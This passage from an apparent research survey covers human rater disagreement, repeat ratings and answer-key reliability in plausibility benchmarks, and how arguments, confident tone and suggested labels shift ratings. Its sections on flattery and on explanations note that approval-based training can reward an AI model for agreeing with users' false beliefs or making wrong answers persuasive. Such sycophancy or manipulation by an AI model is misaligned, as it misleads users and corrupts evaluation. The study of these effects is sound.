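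Individual profiles also pose a privacy risk, because a profile that predicts someone's judgements could be misused in hiring or surveillance. Higashi therefore published the code and overall results but not the individual profiles.

### Flattery

Scoring replies by users' approval can reward flattery. If a user wrongly believes the bakery is now south of Chao, they may rate a reply that agrees higher than one that corrects them. A developer who trains a system on such ratings will teach it to agree with its users.

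One remedy is to collect people's judgements before they see any answer from the system under test. In studies by Gordon et al. and He et al., raters judged existing texts and the systems then predicted the ratings, so the systems' answers could not sway the raters. This protects the test but not the eventual users, because a developer could use the same predictions to write replies that please those users.

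Individualists can also say that the target is a person's lasting view, not a passing reaction. If a compliment raises someone's rating today but would not do so next week, the increase counts as momentary error. This answers the objection about moods, but not about settled false beliefs. Someone who is always wrong about the bakery has a lasting view, and a purely individualist score would reward a system for matching it.

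### Facts that do not vary by reader

*TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the wording of an answer may vary with the reader as long as its truth does not. It cites research in which a model answered 54% of factual questions correctly with the persona of a Trump supporter and 62% with that of an Obama supporter. Adapting to the reader apparently changed the accuracy of the answers as well as their style.

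They found similar gaps in a small language model that received descriptions of imaginary readers from 75 social groups. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, its accuracy was 76.7% on average and 71.4% for the group with the lowest accuracy. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the figures were 67.2% and 59.7%. The researchers then trained the model by rewarding correct answers, a style that suited the reader, and equal accuracy across groups.

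Accuracy for the worst-served group rose to 80.0% on MMLU-Pro and 78.9% on TruthfulQA, within a point of the new averages. The model's style also suited the imaginary readers better. But when the prompt stated the preferred style outright, the worst-served group on MMLU-Pro was still 7.4 points behind the average. Another language model had invented the readers' preferences and judged whether the answers met them, so it is uncertain whether real readers would have noticed an improvement.

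These results suggest that individualists could score facts against an answer key and everything else against each reader's own judgement. But Nguyen, Luo and colleagues tested only questions with a correct answer, and many plausibility items do not fit neatly into either category. For example, a surgeon and a schoolteacher may reasonably give different ratings to Zhang and colleagues' item about an accidental shooting in the army, because they know different things about gunshot wounds. Yet medical records could show that one of them is closer to the truth, and the other might change their rating after seeing them.

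An individualist could therefore judge a system against the rating each person would give after learning the relevant facts. This would no longer reward the system for repeating the mistake about the bakery, and it would still allow for disagreements that remain once raters know the facts. It would also take more work, because someone would have to decide which facts are relevant and present them fairly to every rater.

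## Does the disagreement last when error is removed?

A universalist expects most disagreement to disappear once raters understand the task and pay attention. The other three positions depend on much of it remaining, because a spread of ratings, a community's consensus or a personal view is worth matching only if it reflects more than rater error.

An error here can be a momentary slip or a settled mistake, such as the belief that the bakery moves when Chao turns around. A settled mistake can last as long as any other opinion. Researchers can detect slips without knowing the right answer, but they need to know it to identify a settled mistake.

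### Six ways to disagree about one sentence

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked people how likely one statement was given another, for example that traffic was worse than usual given that there was an accident on the highway. Raters can differ in several ways even on an example this simple.

| Source of disagreement | How it could divide two raters |
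|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | One takes "worse" to mean slower, the other to mean more dangerous |
| Unstated assumptions | One pictures rush hour, the other three in the morning |
| Background knowledge | One drives for a living and knows how fast crews clear a crash |
| Criteria | One asks what probably happened, the other what must have happened |
| Use of the scale | Both feel almost certain, but one never goes above 95 out of 100 |
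| Inattention | One misreads "worse" as "better" |

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, sorts such causes by whether they come from the text, the task or the rater. It also warns that these causes interact. For example, people from different groups may consistently read the same ambiguous sentence in different ways.

Only inattention is always an error, but the other causes don't always produce lasting differences. A rater who notices both meanings of "worse" may choose one today and the other next week. Plank also lists a rater's own uncertainty as a source of variation, and an uncertain rater may have no settled view. Differences in background knowledge tend to last, but one of the raters may be misinformed.

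Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, asked raters whether one sentence followed from another and why. Raters who disagreed had often answered different unspoken questions about the same text. In about 13% of the collection, raters chose the same label for different reasons.

### One peak or two

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether random error could explain the disagreement. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five collections, including Zhang, Duh and colleagues' plausibility corpus. Fifty people judged each pair, using a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. After removing unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable ratings, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They rescaled each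 person's ratings to the same average and spread, so a habit of rating high or low would not look like disagreement.

The test relies on the distribution of ratings that random error should produce. Suppose the slider runs from −50 to 50, and everyone would rate a sentence 20 if they took enough care. Some people will choose 15 and others 27, but the ratings will form a single bell curve around 20. If a sizeable group of ratings clusters around −30 instead, independent errors are a poor explanation, because so many people are unlikely to miss by the same amount in the same direction.

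For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set ten ratings aside and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, and the other could combine several, with the fitting procedure choosing how many. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings set aside. This guards against mistaking a chance cluster for a real group, since a curve fitted to a few stray ratings would predict other people's answers badly.

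One curve was enough for most pairs, but in 20% of pairs a second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. When the two descriptions differed, the one with several curves usually predicted the new ratings better. Some of the disagreements were about the meaning of a word, such as whether swatting something has to be forceful, or whether something must be true if a person confesses it. More careful reading would probably not settle either question. Pairs from the plausibility corpus varied slightly more than those from the other four collections.

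A second peak in the ratings is evidence against independent errors as the explanation, but many raters could still be making the same mistake. The bakery item could easily produce two peaks, with the ratings in one of them wrong. A single peak also doesn't show that all raters share one view. Women's heights form a single peak even though the differences between women are stable, and raters' lasting differences of opinion could form a single peak too.

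The 20% figure also depends on the method. Two overlapping bell curves can fit a single lopsided peak, and ratings near the end of a slider are often lopsided because raters can't go past the end. Some of the apparent second groups may therefore not be separate groups.

Kamath and colleagues tested directly whether the ratings for an item had more than one peak, and could not reject a single peak for any of their 210 items. They built the items from a test that normally makes systems choose between two outcomes, such as whether a drought killed the crops or contaminated the water. Between 25 and 30 people rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 100.

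The test may have missed some second groups, so the apparent contradiction with the earlier study may not be real. Most items had fewer than 30 ratings, and the test seems to have been very conservative. It flagged none of the 210 items, while a test that wrongly flags one single-peaked item in 20 would have flagged about ten by chance. The items also concerned the effects of everyday events, and few would have depended on the meaning of a word like "confess". That makes them a closer match for plausibility judgments, where raters may usually vary around one view rather than split into two camps.

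The ratings still varied considerably. People agreed fairly well on what was very likely or very unlikely, but they did not closely agree that any item was of medium likelihood. When Kamath and colleagues gave 30 of the items to 30 new people, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98, and the distributions did not differ detectably. The spread was therefore not an accident of who took part, but it could still come from slips, because a new group that slips equally often will produce the same spread.

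Kamath and colleagues also found that people took longer over items that caused more disagreement, with a correlation of 0.31. They see this as evidence that the variation comes from difficulty and not from noise. The evidence is weak, because people probably make more mistakes on difficult items as well as thinking about them for longer.

### When raters get more context

Raters disagreed more when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave them more context. The raters saw pairs of related words, such as "boating" and "picnicking", either alone, in sentences or with a full paragraph of context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. If raters disagreed because they filled in missing details differently, more context should have reduced the disagreement.

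People who saw only the words "boating" and "picnicking" generally agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. When people read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, the larger group leaned towards calling the picnicking statement false, while a smaller group still thought it could be true or false. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share default meanings for isolated words, while a paragraph gives them more information to draw their own conclusions from.

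They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that raters make more mistakes on paragraphs because paragraphs take more mental effort. Random mistakes should widen a peak without splitting it, so the researchers measured how much better several curves predicted the ratings than one curve did. This advantage rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but was only 0.22 for paragraphs. The increase from words to sentences therefore looks like real disagreement, while the further increase in variance for paragraphs could come mostly from mental load.

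The researchers call the experiment exploratory, and it did not test the best universalist remedy, which is to add the one detail that raters are filling in differently, such as the time of the highway accident. A paragraph about a canal adds many details instead.

The same study compared the human ratings with the probabilities produced by BERT, an early language model, and found that they matched poorly. That result is now mainly of historical interest, but Kamath and colleagues found a related mismatch in eight models from 2025. When they asked each model about every item 30 times, its answers almost never varied as much as people's and rarely fell in the middle of the scale.

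### Odd events and excluded raters

Eichel and Schulte im Walde collected ratings of three-word statements, each with a subject, a verb and an object. About half described events mentioned in Wikipedia. The researchers made the rest by replacing two of the three words at random, which produced events like rain breaking a belly. The final dataset has 15,571 ratings of 1,733 events, or about nine per event. The table shows how often at least 70% of raters agreed.

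| | Events from Wikipedia | Events with random words |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% said plausible | 622 | 309 |
| At least 70% said implausible | 11 | 46 |
| No 70% majority | 229 | 516 |

Raters reached no clear majority on 27% of the Wikipedia events and 59% of the random ones. Surprisingly, they were far more likely to agree that a random event was plausible than that it was implausible. Eichel and Schulte im Walde suggest that people try to make sense of what they read, especially when the words are abstract. For example, the statement that humor requires a merger sounds like nonsense until someone imagines two comedy clubs merging. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect how hard each rater looked for a sensible reading.

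Chance also explains why some events lacked a majority. If 80% of all possible raters found an event plausible, a group of nine would still fall short of a 70% majority about 26% of the time. Many of the 229 Wikipedia events without a majority could therefore have broad agreement in the population. This is much less likely for the 516 random events that lacked a majority.

Eichel and Schulte im Walde, like Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, removed raters who agreed too little with other people. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski excluded only 14 of 509 workers for this reason, so the effect was probably small. Eichel and Schulte im Walde also excluded people who had rejected more than three quarters of the Wikipedia events they rated. Their exclusions and some other cleaning steps removed 27% of the ratings that had passed the first checks.

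A strict rater who accepts only ordinary events as plausible could fail these checks, so the published ratings may understate real disagreement. The ratings may also still contain many errors, because the checks don't catch occasional slips by raters who are usually careful. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

### Opposite ratings with good reasons

Written reasons can show whether a dissenting rater misread the text. For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) asked native Arabic speakers to rate 9,738 chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness and to justify every rating. Three people rated each reply. The researchers then read the justifications for the 50 replies whose ratings had the highest standard deviations.

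All 50 items had received both a 1 and a 5. The selection almost guaranteed this, because three ratings on this scale are most spread out when they are 1, 1, 5 or 1, 5, 5. People at both extremes also nearly always gave coherent reasons, which is more informative.

In one case, a user asked for a Facebook post about the harms of the hijab, and the model refused. Two raters gave the refusal a 5 because declining to attack the hijab fits Islamic values, while the third gave it a 1 for failing to do the task. In another, a model wrote a story about a woman who shares her inheritance equally with her infant brother. One rater saw nothing wrong with it. The other two gave it a 1 because it praised a division that conflicts with Islamic inheritance law. All the raters seem to have understood the text, but they applied different criteria. A guideline could make them agree only by choosing one criterion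 for them.

Expertise would have resolved some of the other disagreements. One reply about polygamy implied that a man may have no more than two wives, but the Qur'an permits four. Two raters noticed the mistake and gave the reply a 1. The third gave it a 5, commenting only that it suited Islamic culture. In a few cases, a rating contradicted the rater's own explanation, and the researchers classified these as errors.

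The study shows that attentive people can reach opposite conclusions, but not how often they do. The 50 replies are 0.5% of the total, and across the whole collection raters were within one point of each other about 74% of the time. Cultural appropriateness also depends much more on values than plausibility does. The finding about criteria applies best to plausibility, because two raters who both understand the highway text can also judge it by different standards, if one asks what must have happened and the other asks what probably happened.

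In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why raters disagreed in two large collections of preferences between chatbot replies. Raters preferred different replies in 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other, leaving out pairs on which everyone was neutral or had only a slight preference. Three of the researchers then assigned causes to 50 disagreements from each collection. Reply length was the most common cause, at 38% and 44%. An unclear request played a part in 20% and 22%. For example, when a user told a model to pretend to be a database server, one reply described the server and the other acted as one.

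This study's "errors" category, which covers 14% and 24% of the disagreements, refers to flaws in the models' replies, such as invented facts that some raters might miss. The study has no category for careless rating. It therefore doesn't show that fewer than a quarter of the disagreements were purely rater error, although Xu and colleagues cite it for that claim.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues worked out the causes of disagreement from the texts, without asking the raters. If one reply is long and the other short, length will look like a good explanation even when a rater clicked the wrong button. The researchers show that people often have sensible grounds for disagreeing about replies, but the share of disagreement that comes from slips remains unknown. The most common causes they found, such as length and format, are matters of taste that have little to do with plausibility. Of the causes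 they found, unclear wording is the most likely to affect plausibility ratings too.

### Raters who judge their own reasons

*VariErr NLI* comes closer to measuring error. Four raters with training in computational linguistics read 500 pairs of sentences and labeled whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons without names and judged whether each one made sense. If a rater no longer accepted any of their own reasons for a label, that label could count as an error.

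In one pair, the first sentence says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says they can cost as much as $5. One rater had written that the first sentence makes the second true, and another that it makes the second false. Both later rejected their own reasons. The other two had written that the first sentence gives only the lowest price and says nothing about the highest, and all four accepted this reason.

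The raters upheld 88.6% of their own reasons. Removing the rest raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and reduced the average number of different labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50. With no variation, each pair would have one label, so about two thirds of the extra labels remained.

The study therefore found substantial error, as the universalist would expect, but not enough to explain most of the variation. The exact proportions may not apply elsewhere, because the researchers chose pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed. Some extra labels also came from a single rater who saw two possibilities. And deciding whether one sentence follows from another is related to rating plausibility, but is not the same task.

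A stricter check kept a reason only if at least two of the other three raters accepted it. This raised alpha to 0.69 and left an average of 1.28 labels per pair. But some of the extra agreement comes from the check itself, because it removes minority views by vote. The two checks can also conflict. In the newspaper example, two of the other raters accepted the reason for "false" that the rater who wrote it had rejected.

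A rater who rejects their own reason a month later has probably found a mistake, although they may have changed their mind. Upholding the reason is harder to interpret, because it may be sound or the rater may still believe something false. Seeing the other raters' reasons could also have influenced them, and a rater who gives in to the majority rather than to a better argument has hidden a disagreement, not corrected an error. Asking for a new label before showing the other reasons would help to separate these possibilities.

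This method is slow. Each rater spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, for only 500 pairs. *VariErr NLI* therefore also tested whether GPT-4 (2023) could find the errors. Of the 100 labels that GPT-4 rated most doubtful, the raters had withdrawn 46. The best method based on the other raters' judgements found 47, and random guessing would find about 15. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to write the reasons as well as check them. This saves work, but a model can only suggest why someone might choose a label, which may differ from why a particular rater chose it.

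### Asking the same person twice

The study of faces described earlier used repeat ratings to separate lasting views from momentary error. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends them as a routine check, but its review of research on language processing found that few studies report them.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare the same chatbot replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated their first preference in 17 of the 29 comparisons where it had been slight (59%) and in 34 of the other 46 (74%).

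Slips at this rate could produce a lot of disagreement. Suppose everyone has a lasting preference but chooses the other reply by mistake 20% of the time. A person's two answers will match in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, as in the study. Four people who share the same preferences and slip this often will fail to agree unanimously on 59% of pairs. That is more than the 39% Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in their collection with four raters per pair.

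The calculation shows that frequent disagreement is poor evidence of different tastes unless researchers also know how often people disagree with themselves. It doesn't show that the 39% was noise, since the raters in that collection may well have been more consistent, and the two studies treat ties and slight preferences differently.

Other judgements are more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to score how similar two replies were, then rescored some pairs after a delay and in reverse order. Their scores for form, meaning and overall similarity changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points. Scores from different raters had a correlation of 0.69 for form but only 0.45 for meaning. These two measures are not directly comparable, but since raters repeated their own scores so closely, carelessness alone probably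 does not explain their disagreement about meaning.

Researchers can save money by repeating only the most disputed items. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes asking all three of its raters to rescore 220 texts where one rater's original score had differed from the average of the other two by more than 50 points. Two of the raters did so and then discussed their scoring in interviews. However, some items are disputed partly because a rater made a mistake, so agreement will tend to improve the second time even if nobody has changed their mind. The researchers also included 30 less disputed texts, which makes it easier to see how much scores shift in general.

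Repeat ratings also have limits. People who remember their first answer may repeat it without thinking, which makes their views look more stable than they are. If they have learned something between ratings, a real change of mind will count as noise. A person with a settled false belief will give the same wrong answer each time, so repeat ratings will not reveal the error.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, Eichel and Schulte im Walde, and Kamath and colleagues all compared ratings from different people, so their results can't show how much disagreement about plausibility lasts. Researchers could also ask the original raters to rate a few dozen items again several weeks later, and to explain their answers only after the second rating. They could then use the repeated ratings to estimate momentary error, and the explanations to help identify which of the remaining differences come from a false belief,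 a different assumption or a different idea of what "likely" means.

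## Do answer keys and ratings hold up when people are asked again?

Asking people the same questions again can test an answer key as well as a rater. Most benchmarks record each gold label once, when someone builds the dataset, and score every later system against it. If new raters would choose a different answer, a system can lose points for agreeing with them.

Palta, Balepur and colleagues checked two widely used multiple-choice tests in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*. Each Social IQa question is about a person in a described social situation and has three possible answers. The gold label is the majority vote of five people. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, with five possible answers per question, and a second person approved each gold label after the question was complete. The researchers drew 125 questions at random from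 Social IQa and took another 125 from CommonsenseQA.

The researchers had people rate the answers one at a time, on Zhang and colleagues' scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each of the 1,000 answers, and nobody rated two answers to the same question. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.46 for Social IQa and 0.64 for CommonsenseQA. The researchers reasoned that an answer's plausibility shouldn't depend on the other options, so the answer with the highest average rating should be the correct one. In 22.4% of the questions, 28 from each test, that answer was not the gold label.

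In one of these questions, Ash redeems themselves by retaking a test they had failed, and the rater has to say how Ash will feel.

| Answer | Ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| Accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
| Proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

"Proud" has the highest average rating, but the answer key has a different answer, so a system that chooses "proud" gets no credit. All three averages are above 3, the rating for "plausible", and Ash could easily feel all three things at once. The researchers call the question ambiguous because nobody can pick one answer without assuming something the text leaves out.

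However, the ratings are only weak evidence against the key. One person gave "relieved" a 2, and if that person had given it a 5, it would have tied with "proud" at 4.8.

### How many mismatches are due to chance

An average of five ratings is imprecise, so some gold labels will come second by chance even if the whole population would put them first. If single ratings typically differ from an answer's population average by one point, the difference between two averages of five will typically be off by about 0.63 points. The table shows how often a rival answer would get a higher average than the gold label.

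| Gold label's true lead over its rival | Chance that the rival gets the higher average |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 0.25 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 21% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 1.5 | 1% |

The true leads are unknown, but if they were spread evenly between 0 and 2 points, about 13% of questions would show a mismatch even with every gold label correct. The top two answers would also be 1.10 points apart on average, the same gap the researchers found in both tests. Chance could therefore account for a little over half of the 56 mismatches. This estimate is rough because questions with several strong rivals would produce more chance mismatches, and ratings that vary less would produce fewer.

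The gold labels had an average rating of 3.86 on Social IQa and 4.23 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 3.98 and 4.33 for the top-rated answers. The gold label was the top-rated answer in 77.6% of questions, so the whole difference comes from the other 22.4%. In those questions, the gold label was usually rated only slightly lower, by about half a point on average.

Some of the mismatched questions are defective. When the researchers read them, the most common problems were ambiguity and answers that did not fit the question, while most of the other questions they read had no obvious fault. For example, the options for a CommonsenseQA question about what a person would need to do if their captain died at sea include crossing the street, having a party and experiencing life. Confusing questions are also more prone to chance mismatches, because they may leave no answer clearly ahead, and chance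 then decides which one gets the highest average rating.

Nine language models of the time also did worse on the mismatched questions, though their scores are now only of historical interest. On average, they chose the gold label in 54% of the mismatched questions from Social IQa, compared with 84% of the others. For CommonsenseQA, the figures were 63% and 83%.

### Choosing among all the options

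People also saw each question with all its answers and chose the best one. Five people answered each question, and five more were added if no answer led by at least two votes. This time the majority matched the gold label in over 87% of questions. Even on the questions that were mismatched earlier, people's choices agreed with the gold label about 70% of the time.

This suggests that most of the mismatches are not mistakes in the key, since people who see all the options, as the benchmarks' users do, usually choose the key's answer. The new choices differed more from the new ratings than from the key. The majority's choice was also the top-rated answer in only about 78% of questions, so the ratings differed from the choices about as often as they differed from the key.

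One reason is that the other options affect how people read a question. A CommonsenseQA question asks what friends might do plenty of when they get together to watch a film. "Enjoy stories", "pass time" and "have fun" are all acceptable, and a person who sees only one of them has no reason to mark it down. Someone who sees all three has to look for a difference and may try to guess which answer the writer had in mind.

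Nobody rated two answers to the same question, so an answer could also rank first because its five raters happened to be generous. By contrast, a person who chooses among the options applies the same standard to all of them.

Averages and votes can also favor different answers, even when the same people provide both. Suppose three people rate answer A 5 and answer B 4, while two people rate A 1 and B 4. A wins the vote by three to two, but B has the higher average, 4.0 against 3.4. "The most plausible answer" could mean the one with the most votes or the one with the highest average, and a universalist has to decide which before writing the key.

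*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found a much larger discrepancy when people judged the overall quality of chatbot replies. Raters scored single replies from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose the better of two replies or called them equal. The scores and choices gave the same result in only 40.6% of 500 comparisons, compared with the roughly 33% expected by chance.

Most conflicts between the two methods involved ties. In 45% of comparisons, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and in 14% they picked opposite winners. The difference in method doesn't fully explain the conflicts, because people often disagreed even when they used the same method. Quality also covers more than plausibility. One group preferred a dense reply and found the other dull, while another group marked the same reply down for being dense and not following the instructions.

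People tend to agree more when they choose than when they rate. In the study of Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, alpha rose to 0.66 and 0.71 when people saw all the answers. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports a similar result for experts who judged images. Kappa was 0.373 for direct choices between two images and 0.306 for choices the researchers inferred from single ratings.

Higher agreement doesn't always make forced choice the better method, because forcing a choice can create a winner where there is hardly any difference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gives an example with LLM judges. GPT-4o-mini's scores for two sets of replies differed by an average of only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale. It still picked winners when it had to compare the replies directly, and often changed its verdict when asked again. An answer key made by forced choice could likewise hide that people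 find "relieved" and "proud" almost equally plausible.

### The same people, two weeks later

An answer key can also fail because the people who made it would not repeat their own answers. In *Consistency is Key*, 16 people labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks, then labelled the same texts again two weeks later. They gave the same label 74.2% of the time, and the most consistent person did so 81.5% of the time. The study selected texts on which earlier raters had disagreed, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary texts.

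The task closest to plausibility was deciding whether one sentence follows from another. People disagreed with their own earlier label 27% of the time and with another person's label 41% of the time. Momentary changes in a person's judgment could therefore account for about two thirds of the disagreement between people on these texts, and lasting differences between people would account for the rest.

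Unanimous labels don't always hold up with new raters either. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) describes a plan to check raters' work with 12 sentence pairs whose original labels were unanimous, but the new raters varied systematically on unanimous pairs too. This isn't very surprising, because if one person in five would reject a label, five randomly chosen people will still all accept it about a third of the time.

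### Ratings after an argument

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested whether reading an argument beforehand changes people's ratings. They reused 100 of the 250 questions, taking the gold answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer from each. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, then wrote one argument for and one against each answer.

One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the gold answer is a bedroom. GPT-4o's argument for this answer was that a bedroom is private and quiet, and its argument against was that people in many households share one. Both arguments draw attention to circumstances that may or may not apply to the person in the question, without adding any evidence about that person.

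Five people rated each answer after reading the argument for it, five after reading the argument against it and five after reading both. The table compares these 3,000 new ratings with the earlier ones, which people gave without reading any argument. The changes are in brackets.

| Raters read | Social IQa, gold | Social IQa, wrong | CommonsenseQA, gold | CommonsenseQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
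| No argument | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| Argument for | 3.84 (−0.26) | 2.81 (+0.47) | 3.91 (−0.44) | 2.86 (+0.45) |
| Argument against | 2.72 (−1.39) | 1.85 (−0.49) | 3.28 (−1.08) | 1.96 (−0.45) |
| Both | 3.36 (−0.75) | 2.39 (+0.05) | 3.70 (−0.65) | 2.24 (−0.17) |

Arguments against the gold answers had the largest effect. On Social IQa, they lowered the gold answers' average rating from "likely" to just below "plausible". Gold answers still scored higher than wrong ones whenever both had the same kind of argument. But the order could reverse on Social IQa when the arguments favored the wrong answer, since wrong answers with an argument for them averaged 2.81 and gold answers with an argument against them averaged 2.72. On CommonsenseQA, the gold answers would stay ahead, by 3.28 to 2.86.

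Arguments in favor of an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers by about 0.46 points but lowered the ratings of gold answers. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People don't usually argue for something obvious, so raters who read an argument that an obvious answer is plausible may take it to mean that the answer is at most plausible, and lower a rating that would otherwise have been a 5.

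This is a reasonable guess, but the study did not test it. Researchers could test it directly by describing answers as "plausible" in some arguments and "almost certain" in others. If Grice's maxim explains the drop, the drop should be smaller with the stronger wording.

Raters had more to read and may have been less careful, which could also explain part of the pattern. Random answers pull every average towards 3, the middle of the scale. If a quarter of the raters had answered at random, the average for Social IQa's gold answers would have fallen by about 0.28 points, close to the actual drop of 0.26. But the average for wrong answers would have risen by only about 0.17, much less than the actual rise of 0.47. Carelessness might explain the lower ratings for gold answers, but the arguments probably persuaded some people that wrong answers were more plausible.

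The evidence is also weaker for Social IQa than for CommonsenseQA. The overall change in Social IQa ratings after arguments in favor was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), although all the other changes were. But that test combined gold and wrong answers, whose ratings moved in opposite directions, so it is a poor test of either change.

The researchers also describe an anchoring effect, in which an answer's original rating limits how much an argument can raise it. For gold answers, the change in rating was 0.46 to 0.51 points lower for each extra point in the original average. Chance would produce much of this, because when an average of five ratings is high partly by luck, the next five ratings will usually be lower. If single ratings typically vary by one point, luck alone would make the change about 0.4 points lower for each extra point.

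The study compared groups and did not follow individuals, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind or how long the effect lasted. The researchers chose GPT-4o to write all the arguments because people in a small pilot found its arguments the most convincing of the four models tested. Weaker arguments might have had less effect, and arguments from current models could have more.

### Confident wording and suggested answers

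A confident tone can affect ratings even without an argument. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues (2023) told language models to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowd workers, who did not see these instructions, marked whether the answers contained factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

| Style of answer | Errors found by crowd workers | Errors found by researchers |
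|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in about twice as many assertive answers as cautious ones. The crowd workers found errors in less than a third as many assertive answers as the researchers did. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which helps explain their lower error rate. It doesn't explain why the workers missed so many errors in the assertive answers, especially since they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers' labels may also contain mistakes and biases, but those are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

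These raters were judging truth, not plausibility, but a confident tone could also make an unlikely event sound more likely without being evidence that it happened. A confident tone also seems to affect how much people like an answer. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, though this may be because better answers sounded more assertive.

The questions raters answer first can also affect their ratings. In the same research, some people went through a checklist of errors before rating an answer's overall quality, while others rated only the quality. The first group's quality ratings were more closely related to the errors. The researchers took this as a sign that the checklist had influenced what people paid attention to.

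LLM judges are also sensitive to tone, so they are not a simple remedy. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that assertive or wordy phrasing could lead them to prefer a worse answer in a direct comparison. Scoring each answer separately reduced the problem, which is another reason not to assume that choosing between answers is always better than rating them.

A label suggested by a model can influence raters more directly. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 people on tasks that had several reasonable answers. People who saw a model's suggested label before choosing their own often adopted it, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. They felt more confident but did not work faster. Models appeared to perform better when scored against these labels. Such scores partly measure how well a model agrees with its own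 suggestions.

### Stating the conditions

Most people who saw all the options agreed with the old keys, and gold answers kept their lead when both answers came with the same kind of argument, so these results do not show that human judgement is useless as a target. They do show that a rating depends not only on the sentence but also on what else the rater has read, which question the rater answers and whether alternatives are visible. An evaluator who reports only "humans rated this 4.1" leaves out conditions that could change the number by more than a point.

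Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that researchers should treat labelling as measurement by defining the concept, choosing a way to measure it, and then checking whether the results are repeatable and whether they measure the right thing. By this standard, the definition of what is being measured should include the conditions under which raters read the text, much as a doctor records whether a patient's blood pressure was taken at rest.

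The universalist then has to specify the conditions under which the one answer holds. This is easy for the bakery, because geography settles the matter. For a gold answer on Social IQa, the correct rating could be the average of 4.11 given with no argument or the 3.36 given after arguments on both sides, and it is not obvious which. People who have heard both sides are better informed in one sense, but they may give too much weight to a far-fetched possibility that a model has described well. A key that only ranks two answers by plausibility is easier to defend than one that gives exact ratings, provided the answers are far enough apart.

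Scoring a system against the full spread of ratings can mislead when the ratings combine different conditions. If half the raters read an argument for an answer and half read one against it, their combined ratings could form two peaks even if they would all have agreed without the arguments. This split might look like a lasting disagreement, but a system that matched it would be reproducing an effect of the study's design.

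Community consensus has the opposite problem, because people may agree only because they have read the same model's arguments. Their answers would then look like shared common sense when they partly reflect the model's influence. Asking people before they see the model's answers, as with flattery, would help here too.

If an argument's effect on a person's rating soon fades, individualists can treat the argument as a source of momentary error, as they would a passing compliment. If the effect lasts, the person's view may really have changed, but an individualist may still not want to reward a system for changing it with a misleading argument. An evaluator could check whether the effect lasts by asking people for a rating before the argument, right after it and some weeks later.

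The right conditions also depend on what the evaluator wants to know. Chatbot users usually read an answer together with its explanation, so a rating of both best describes their experience. But a developer who trains a system on such ratings could reward it for making wrong answers sound plausible. It would be safer to have one group rate the answer alone and another rate it with the explanation. The difference between the ratings would show how persuasive the explanation is. Where the facts are known, the evaluator could penalize a system whose explanations make false answers more believable.

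## Does the choice of target change which system looks best?

The choice of target matters in practice when different targets rank systems in different orders, and such cases are easy to construct. Suppose two systems label 100 statements "plausible" or "implausible". On 60 of the statements, 95% of people give the same answer. On the other 40, people split 55% to 45%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
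| Matches the majority on the 60 clear statements | 59 | 55 |
| Matches the majority on the 40 contested statements | 18 | 26 |
| Score against the majority's answers | 77 | 81 |
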